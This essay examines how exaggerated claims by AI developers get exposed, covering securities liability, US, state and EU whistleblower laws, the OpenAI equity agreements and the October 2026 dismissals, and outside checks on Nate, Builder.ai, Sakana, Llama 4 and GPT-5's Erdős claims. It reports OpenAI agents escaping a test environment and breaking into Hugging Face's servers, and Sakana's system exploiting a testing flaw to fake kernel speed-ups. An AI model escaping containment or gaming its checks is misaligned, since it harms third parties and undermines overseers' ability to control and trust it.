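
Anyone can now read Anthropic's prospectus, the document a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. It includes 93 pages of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). One is that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

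False statements in a prospectus are riskier for a company than false statements elsewhere. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares from the offering can sue over a material misstatement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, as Rule 10b-5 would require. The statutory protection for forecasts, which helped Tesla, does not cover IPOs. Courts can still dismiss a suit if the prospectus contained clear enough warnings, so its risk factors protect the company as well as inform investors.

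To sue under Section 11, Anthropic's investors must show that their own shares came from the offering. This may be hard for people who bought on the exchange, because up to 315 million other shares could enter the market on the first day and many more will follow.

Anthropic will also have to publish results every quarter, starting with those for 2026, and the public can compare them with what executives said earlier. The comparison is most useful for claims that should eventually show up in revenue. Analysts, who exposed many of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues, also follow listed companies. The first to cover Anthropic were optimistic. In *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, Moadel (2026) counted three firms with bullish price targets within days of the listing. Twenty-two banks handled the offering, and their analysts have a commercial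 reason not to upset a client that may soon need to raise more money.

A listing also creates a large group of people who can sue together. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). These investors all paid a public price and saw the same documents, which makes a class action practical, and lawyers can find one worthwhile even if no single investor lost much. After the IonQ ruling, though, the lawyers need better evidence than a short seller's anonymous interviews.

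### Claims about the speed of research

Several AI developers say that AI is speeding up their own research, and outsiders would find an exaggeration here especially hard to expose. Anthropic has made the claim in two quite different forms. In *When AI builds itself*, published as the company prepared to go public, Anthropic wrote that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also wrote that its AI, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

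These statements are compatible because writing code is only part of research. A team can produce eight times as much code while spending most of its time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next. But a reader who remembers only the larger number will overestimate the progress, even if that number is accurate.

"Significantly faster" is hard to disprove because it could describe research that moves 20% faster or 80% faster. Even an employee with all the company's records could show that the phrase was false only if there had been almost no gain. Courts have dismissed claims because the statements at issue were too general, as in the suit about Tesla's driver-assistance technology, and they would probably dismiss a claim over this phrase too.

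The figure for code is specific enough to be proved false, but the records needed to check it are inside the company. If a former engineer revealed that the true multiple was four, investors might not care, because customers pay for the finished model, not the amount of code behind it. The share price might then fall by less than it does on a normal day, so short sellers would earn nothing and shareholders would have trouble proving that the false figure had caused them a loss.

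The speed of research still affects the company's value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a business plan centered on AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept this plan are paying partly for research speed, so strong evidence that AI was barely helping research could move the share price a great deal.

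A detector needs a claim specific enough to test. If a developer said that one kind of experiment took its staff ten weeks in 2024 and three weeks in 2026, a former employee who had worked on those experiments could say whether that was true.

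## Whistleblowing at AI developers

An employee can check an AI developer's claim about its research against the company's own records, which no short seller can do. Whether the law protects or rewards an employee who reports a discrepancy depends largely on to whom the company made the claim.

Suppose an AI developer announces, "Our AI now does half our research." Last month the AI worked on 500 of the company's 1,000 research tasks, but staff had to redo 350 of those, so it completed only 150, or 15% of the total. An engineer who has seen these records believes the claim is false. The company might answer that "does" only means "attempts", much as Presto used its own definition of "non-intervention". The engineer does not have to win that argument to be legally protected, because most whistleblower laws require only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law.

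### One claim, four audiences

If the developer made the claim to investors, it may have broken Rule 10b-5, whether or not its shares are listed. The engineer can send the records to the SEC and may receive an award if the penalties exceed $1 million. But the SEC rarely brings such cases against large private companies. Winship examined the SEC's fraud actions against private companies in fiscal years 2016 to 2019 and found very few against unicorns (*Private Company Fraud and Enforcement*, CLS Blue Sky Blog).

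If the developer used the claim to win money from the government, the False Claims Act may apply and the engineer could file a qui tam suit. AI developers have government customers. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The claim would also have to matter to the government's decision to pay. A department that buys a chatbot for office work has little reason to care how the supplier does its research, but it would care if it were paying for an automated research system and the supplier had said it already ran one.

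State AI laws cover some claims in the safety documents they require. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The engineer's case would be strongest if the developer had used the "half our research" figure to assess whether people could lose control of its AI.

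However, a developer has more reason to understate its progress to a safety regulator than to overstate it. For example, it might tell investors that AI does half its research while telling California regulators that AI does too little of it to be dangerous. An employee who noticed the contradiction would have good reason to check both statements against the developer's records.

A false claim made only in a blog post or an interview may not break any law that an employee could usefully report. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive advertising, but it would apply only if the post helped sell a product, and the employee could not expect a reward comparable to what the SEC pays whistleblowers. However, investors also read blogs, so a false post can still be part of a securities fraud, as media articles were in the SEC's case against Theranos.

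| Who heard the claim | Main law against it | Possible reward for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Rule 10b-5 | SEC award |
| A government customer | False Claims Act | Share of the money recovered |
| A state regulator, in a required safety document | SB 53 or a similar state law | None |
| The public, in a blog post or interview | Often none, unless the claim helped sell shares or a product | Usually none |

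### Federal protection from retaliation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. An employee fired for doing so has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can win back the job and lost pay.

For years the act protected fewer people than lawmakers intended. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended the protections to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, which matters for people at AI units such as Google DeepMind. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the 2002 act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

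The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and entitles whistleblowers who win their case to twice their lost pay, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court settled this in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), ruling against a man who had complained only to senior managers before his company dismissed him.

The order of events can therefore decide a case. Suppose the engineer tells a manager on Monday that the company has misled investors, is fired on Friday and writes to the SEC the following week. If the company is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers the dismissal. If it is private, neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank does. Had the engineer written to the SEC before speaking to the manager, Dodd-Frank could have applied whether the company was listed or private.

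For an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months, the difference is large:

- Lost pay under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: 1.5 × $400,000 = $600,000
- Double lost pay under Dodd-Frank: $1.2 million

Neither law gives much protection to an employee who goes to the press instead. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. Since 2016, trade-secret law has given immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but not to people who reveal it to a reporter.

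### What California's SB 53 added

California already had a general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or to a manager with authority to deal with it. The law also forbids policies that stop staff from reporting to the authorities, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An engineer at a private developer in San Francisco who lost their job after telling such a manager about securities fraud could sue under state law, even though the federal laws would not help. The state law covers only employees, so a contractor could not sue under it.

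SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, builds on that law. It applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* distinguishes two kinds of report:

- Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, including a false statement in a safety document.
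- Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, has the law's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

The danger must be a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or an AI escaping its developer's control. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for concerns and report on it to the board every quarter.

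A report under SB 53 can lead a developer to correct a false claim without the public learning of it. The law gives employees no explicit protection for going public, and the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law. If the engineer reported a false safety document, the attorney general could expose it by suing, but if the developer corrected it quietly, investors and customers would still believe the original claim.

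### The argument over SB 53

The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of the bill had protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments in September 2025 removed protection for most of them and limited which dangers could be reported. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft and called the narrower definition concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that employees would have to show in advance how much damage a safety problem would cause, which they could not predict.

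Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, answered that very broad protection would let some people use the law unfairly against companies. Gandhi said the aim was to protect the public while taking the developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called it a bold step because it let employees report dangerous practices that broke no law. The newspaper pointed out that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways had allowed such reports for years and also covered contractors.

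The bill had a wide range of supporters, including labour groups and Anthropic, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Some critics thought it did too much. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argued that California already had significant protection for whistleblowers and that the new provisions would have serious side-effects.

As the critics say, many employees could warn of a serious danger and have no protection under SB 53. The threshold is also odd, since a risk to 49 people would not count. But any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, so the newspaper went too far in describing employees in other roles as unprotected. For an overstatement in a safety document, the employee's role therefore matters less than what the document says, because SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and safety plans but not about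 how fast research is moving.

The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more. LawAI expects the threat of damages to have some effect, while *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls the remedies ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation.

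### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and penalises false statements. The state relies on its existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers contractors as well as employees, and both can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without showing that dozens of people might die.

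Illinois enacted an AI safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Since 2025, the state's general whistleblower law has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as violations of law. Audits could make an employee's report more useful, because an engineer could tell the auditors which records to ask for.

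In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers contractors, relatives who might suffer retaliation and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

The Commission can also fine a developer of general-purpose AI for answering a formal request with misleading information. If the hypothetical developer repeated its claim in such an answer, an employee in Paris could report it with legal protection. An employee in San Francisco could use the same channel but, if fired, would probably have to rely on American law.

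### The federal bill for AI employees

The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts deal with fraud and were not written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill aimed at AI companies on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, listed no later action.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). A draft of a broader bill from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), contained a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Congress was still considering several competing AI proposals in October (Hashim and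 Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to the public or to national security, or any violation of federal law committed during the development, deployment or use of AI. The second category gets less attention but matters more for overstated research progress, because securities fraud violates federal law. If courts accepted that a false claim about AI research was closely enough connected to AI development, an engineer at a private company could report it to a manager and have federal protection without going to the SEC first.

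Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at independent evaluation organisations often test models under a partnership with the developer, not a paid contract. The bill would not protect researchers in this position if they reported that a company had published only its best test results. It also omits violations of state law, so it would not protect someone who reported a false statement that broke only SB 53.

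### What changes when a developer lists its shares

SpaceX employees gained whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company listed in June 2026, and Anthropic employees gained it in November. Google and Meta employees have had it for much longer. OpenAI's confidential filing for a listing does not by itself give its employees this protection.

| Situation | Private developer | Listed developer |
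|---|---|---|
| An engineer in California tells a manager that investors were misled | State law applies | State law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply |
| An engineer reports the fraud to the SEC | Dodd-Frank applies | Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply |
| The false claim appears only in a blog post | Someone must connect it to a private sale of shares | It may have misled anyone who bought shares on the exchange |
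| An engineer wants to sell shares | The company usually controls when and to whom | The engineer can sell on the exchange, subject to lock-ups and insider-trading rules |

A stock market listing may matter most for a developer's blog posts. The public can buy a listed company's shares within seconds of reading a post, and US courts have long applied Rule 10b-5 to public statements that would influence investors. A claim like "Our AI now does half our research" could therefore be harmless boasting while the developer is private but grounds for an SEC complaint after it lists, provided the claim is specific and important enough to investors.

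Even after the company went public, the engineer would have to explain to the SEC what research tasks are, how the company counts them, and why redoing a task means the AI did not complete it.

### The OpenAI agreements

The best-known dispute about employees' freedom to speak began at OpenAI in 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned.

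William Saunders, who left OpenAI the same year, later told a Senate committee that employees who did not sign the agreement would lose all their equity, and that those who did could not tell anyone it existed. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat could still have worked, because employees who signed had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not carry it out.

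In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were still legal, and asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism. They also pointed out that AI companies hold private information about their systems' capabilities and limits. Employees would need to disclose that kind of information to expose overstated progress, but the signatories were mainly concerned about danger.

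In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements with employees could stop them from reporting violations to the authorities. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the government. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

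The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. The SEC can act even if the agreement has not silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. They want Congress to create a similar rule for AI, because an agreement that no court would enforce can still frighten an employee who does not know it is unenforceable.

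### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. In early October OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" by violating policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity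 incidents’*).

The researchers denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR and was told that the reason was the way he had communicated with it. He said that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
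- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an error by OpenAI had left accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes.

The last two accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article that criticises OpenAI. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is not neutral. Koch notes that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show what the researchers shared. Disappearing messages do not show this either, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct.

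On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of November 13.

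Existing whistleblower laws might not help the researchers even if their account is accurate. The California laws protect reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and neither METR nor Redwood Research is an authority. Grassley's bill has a similar limit. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, not making a formal report, so any legal dispute might depend on OpenAI's internal rules and their employment contracts.

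The case could still discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. An evaluator often needs someone inside the company to explain how it ran a test or which results it left out. A nervous employee may answer only the exact question asked. The researchers said that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

### Why employees have warned about danger

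None of these disclosures was about a developer overstating its research progress. Neither was the warning by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026, that AI could become too powerful for people to control. US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The New York City Council invited Coxon to a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

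The closest case is an internal warning at OpenAI. Casar wrote in his letter, citing *The New York Times*, that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. The employees' warning would have been evidence of an overstatement if OpenAI had publicly claimed that its monitoring worked well. Casar instead complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of an earlier reply to him.

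Employees' shares are one plausible reason for the pattern. Suppose the engineer owns $2 million of the developer's shares, and exposing the claim would cut their price by 40% and lead to a $20 million SEC penalty. The engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance of receiving an award:

- Loss on the shares: 40% × $2 million = $800,000
- Possible award: $2 million to $6 million
- Expected award: $200,000 to $600,000

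Speaking out would cost the engineer money even if nobody retaliated. If the truth were going to come out soon anyway, the engineer would lose the $800,000 in either case and would have more reason to seek the award.

A warning about danger may not have the same effect on the share price, because it can imply that the technology is very powerful. Anthropic completed a record share sale about two months after Coxon's warning. Employees who warn of danger may still lose a lot of money if the company can take back their equity, as Kokotajlo feared. At a private developer, employees usually depend on the company to organise sales of their shares, which gives it influence over them long before any dispute reaches a court. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to state that taking back equity is a form of retaliation, because courts might treat the value of private shares as too speculative to compensate.

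Money cannot be the whole explanation, because Kokotajlo was willing to give up a fortune. Many people joined AI companies because they thought the technology could be catastrophic, and *More on SB 53* traces the whistleblower clauses in AI laws to this culture. These employees may feel a duty to warn the public about a dangerous model but not to protect wealthy investors from an inflated percentage. An exaggeration about research speed is also harder to recognise. Kokotajlo could read his agreement, but the engineer needs the company's task records and its definition of "does" to check the percentage.

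Another possibility is that the leading developers have rarely made research claims that their own employees consider false. The public record cannot confirm this. Employees are the first to reveal only about 4% of corporate frauds, on the rough estimate from the studies by Dyck and colleagues. If that rate applied to AI developers and they had made five fraudulent claims about their research, there would still be an 82% chance that no employee had been the first to expose any of them:

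- 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82

Whistleblowers may also have filed reports that the public cannot see. The SEC does not normally announce receiving a tip, and a qui tam suit begins under seal. Dinesh Thakur's suit against Ranbaxy stayed sealed for about six years, which is longer than the time since Kokotajlo refused to sign.

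## Journalists and outside testers as checks on AI claims

Employees of small AI start-ups have exposed overstated technology, usually by talking to reporters. Employees of the leading developers have not, but outsiders have checked several of those companies' claims by trying the software themselves or because they knew the subject better than the company did.

### Nate

Nate, a New York start-up that Albert Saniger founded in about 2018, made an app that was supposed to buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. It charged shoppers $1 a purchase, and Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases.

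In 2022 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the AI shopping startup Nate had hired workers in the Philippines to type in customers' details for a significant portion of its 2021 transactions. The report cited two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices. Another source said Nate had not told at least some of the investors it approached about the workers. Readers were discussing the story on June 6 under Slashdot's *AI Shopping Startup's AI Was Actually Just Low Cost Workers* (2022).

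Customers could see that some orders went through hours after they pressed the button. But a slow order has many possible causes, and only someone inside Nate could say that the cause was a person typing in the order.

Federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors completed the purchases. In late 2021, Saniger also allegedly had engineers write simple bots to handle some orders, after telling investors that Nate did not use bots.

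Prosecutors say Saniger told staff to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it and called the data a trade secret. This may explain why The Information's account was milder than the prosecutors'. An employee could know that people were entering orders without knowing what share of orders the software handled.

If the charges are right, the article did not immediately end the fundraising. The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing-Related Securities Fraud* (2025) dates the alleged fraud from spring 2019 to December 2022, about six months after the article was published. Saniger raised more than $42 million over that period. With no share price to fall, investors who missed the story or preferred the founder's explanation could carry on as before.

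About a year after the first article, Gehan reported in *Coatue-Backed ‘AI’ Shopping Startup Nate Has Slashed Most Staff* that Nate had stopped processing payments. Press coverage may have contributed, but the business was already weak. Orders had surged when Nate gave new customers $50 to spend and dropped back as soon as the offer ended.

Fortune (2025) noted that the indictment followed The Information's report. The prosecutors' announcement credited the FBI and the SEC but did not mention the article, so its role in the case is unclear. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). A detailed indictment therefore supports the 2022 article's central claim, but there is no verdict.

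### Builder.ai and AllHere

Builder.ai faced two accusations, almost six years apart, that people often treat as one. In August 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, *The Wall Street Journal* published Purnell and Olson's *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*. The company said that AI largely automated its development of mobile apps, but several current and former employees told the *Journal* that it was exaggerating.

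The reporters' documents and interviews suggested that engineers in India and elsewhere did most of the work, according to an extract in Slashdot's *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy* (2019). The Next Web's *This startup’s ‘AI’ to build your apps* (2019) reports that the company called its method "Human-assisted AI". The company thus admitted that people were involved but not how much they did, so evidence of human labour alone could not refute its claim, and the reporters had to show that people did more of the work than it implied.

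Builder.ai kept raising money, and Microsoft later became an investor. The company collapsed in 2025 over its sales figures. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reported that the company had given lenders a sales forecast of $220 million for 2024, while actual sales were about $50 million. The *Financial Times* found a similar gap for the previous year, when reported sales of $180 million were revised down to about $45 million. The lenders could see the problem without understanding software, because they had the forecast and the company had to give its auditor revised accounts.

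After Builder.ai's bankruptcy, the accusation about its technology resurfaced in a false form, as news outlets around the world reported that 700 engineers in India had pretended to be its AI. *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a software industry newsletter, repeated the story, then interviewed former employees and withdrew it in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. About 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company announced it in December 2023. Builder.ai separately sold the services of 500 to 1,000 outside developers, who built apps for customers. The *Financial Times* traced the number 700 to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting.

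Former engineers have an interest in defending their work, and several feared the story would damage their careers. But the newsletter also made an argument that does not rely on their word. Customers who waited half an hour for code would suspect that a person was writing it. To answer within a few minutes, the hidden engineers would have had to use AI themselves, and by 2024 the company could have given customers that AI directly.

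That reasoning does not apply to 2019, when no such models were available. The *Journal*'s report and the newsletter's correction can both be right because they describe the same company at times more than four years apart. The revised sales figures are irrelevant to both.

In November 2024, prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, founder of the educational AI start-up AllHere Education, with fraud and identity theft. The US Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) describes a scheme to inflate the company's finances, and the charges do not concern whether its AI worked. Counting AllHere as an "AI fraud" would therefore overstate how often the authorities detect false technical claims.

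### Sakana AI's speed-ups

On February 20, 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that used AI models to write faster kernels for CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's programming platform. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. AI models run the same few operations an enormous number of times, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and use.

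Sakana said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models. Its own figures showed much smaller gains for complete models. Two image-recognition models ran 1.24 and 1.4 times as fast, according to Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels with the announcement, and outsiders who tested them could not reproduce the speed-ups. A fair test has to check a kernel's answer as well as its speed, because a kernel can run fast by skipping the calculation. Sakana's system, which Clark (2025) described in *Import AI 401* as having "marked its own homework", had found a memory flaw in the testing software that let it avoid this check in some cases.

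By February 24 Sakana had confirmed the flaw, apologised and promised a revised paper. It had already caught the system reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those results, so it knew the system could cheat, but it missed other examples. This looks more like carelessness than fraud, because a company trying to hide the flaw probably wouldn't have published the kernels.

Sakana took another seven months to publish clean figures. In the company's paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from a public benchmark. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all the tasks, and 1.49 times after the researchers removed those with loopholes. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times.

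A handful of such results can dominate an average. Suppose 98 kernels really run 1.5 times as fast and two fake ones appear to run 80 times as fast:

- 98 × 1.5 + 2 × 80 = 307
- 307 ÷ 100 = 3.07

Two false results in a hundred are enough to double the average. The system made programs faster, but by far less than the company first announced.

### Meta's Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model that anyone could download, on April 5, 2025. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta wrote that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

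Users soon questioned Llama 4's benchmark score. Meta had entered a model with "Experimental" in its name but had not explained that the score did not apply to the downloadable version, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. When *The Verge* asked about this, Meta answered that it experimented with many versions.

On April 8 LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its rules and wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to please human voters (Willison, 2025). LMArena also tested the ordinary version, which ranked 32nd by April 11, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark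 rankings*.

Outsiders could measure the gap between the two versions, but they could not tell whether Meta had meant to mislead anyone. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, addressed that question nine months later. He told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start a company and was openly critical of Meta's management, but the public comparisons had already supported him on this point.

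*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the site in the weeks before the release, and that LMArena let companies do this without publishing all the results. If the 27 had been equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would on average have been about 20 points too high, and Meta could choose to announce that model. LMArena's own practice as an outside tester could therefore inflate the scores it published.

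### OpenAI and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. He said all of these problems had been open for decades. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of such questions, some of them famously hard.

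Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The Decoder explains that Bloom's site marks a problem as "open" if he personally does not know of a solution, so someone may have solved it years ago.

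The mathematician Mark Sellke had written, correctly, that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil restated this as "previously unsolved" and later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Finding forgotten solutions in a scattered literature is useful, but it is different from proving something new. Later models have solved famous open problems, so the episode is evidence about one announcement, not about the limits of AI.

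### Why these corrections took days

| Claim | Who found the fault | What they could examine | Time until the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's speed-ups | Users who ran the kernels | More than 17,000 released programs | At most 4 days |
| Llama 4's leaderboard score | Users, then LMArena | A downloadable model and the recorded votes | 3 days |
| Ten solved Erdős problems | Thomas Bloom | Published mathematics | About 1 day |

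None of these people needed a source inside the company, a lawyer or much money. Bloom could check the claim without using GPT-5, because the claim relied on the word "open" on Bloom's own website, and the solutions GPT-5 had found were in existing papers. Publicly correcting a claim also earns some credit among colleagues, which is enough reward for an evening's work.

To check a claim, outsiders need to be able to examine what it describes, as Sakana's critics could. Being able to buy or use the product is not enough. Anyone could download Nate's app, but the alleged deception lasted about three years because customers saw the finished order and not who had typed it in.

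Publication also does not guarantee that anyone will look. Lange and colleagues note that METR found faults in about 40 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana had used. Researchers had made it the standard test for AI-written kernels despite these faults. The quick corrections also concerned famous companies or spectacular numbers. A modest exaggeration by an obscure developer might go unnoticed in a public file for years.

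Outsiders cannot run an unreleased model to check a claim about it. A claim about the speed of a laboratory's own research is even harder to check, because access to the model would not be enough. An outsider would need to know how long projects took before and after the staff began using AI, and how the company decided which projects to count.

### Testing AI research from outside

The closest substitute is to give public models an AI research task and see how far they get. On October 7, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published such a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that neither model had seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

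OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. To see what these percentages mean, suppose the usual method scores 50 on some test and the human invention scores 60:

- GPT-5.6 Sol: 50 + 15% × 10 = 51.5
- Claude Fable 5: 50 + 2% × 10 = 50.2

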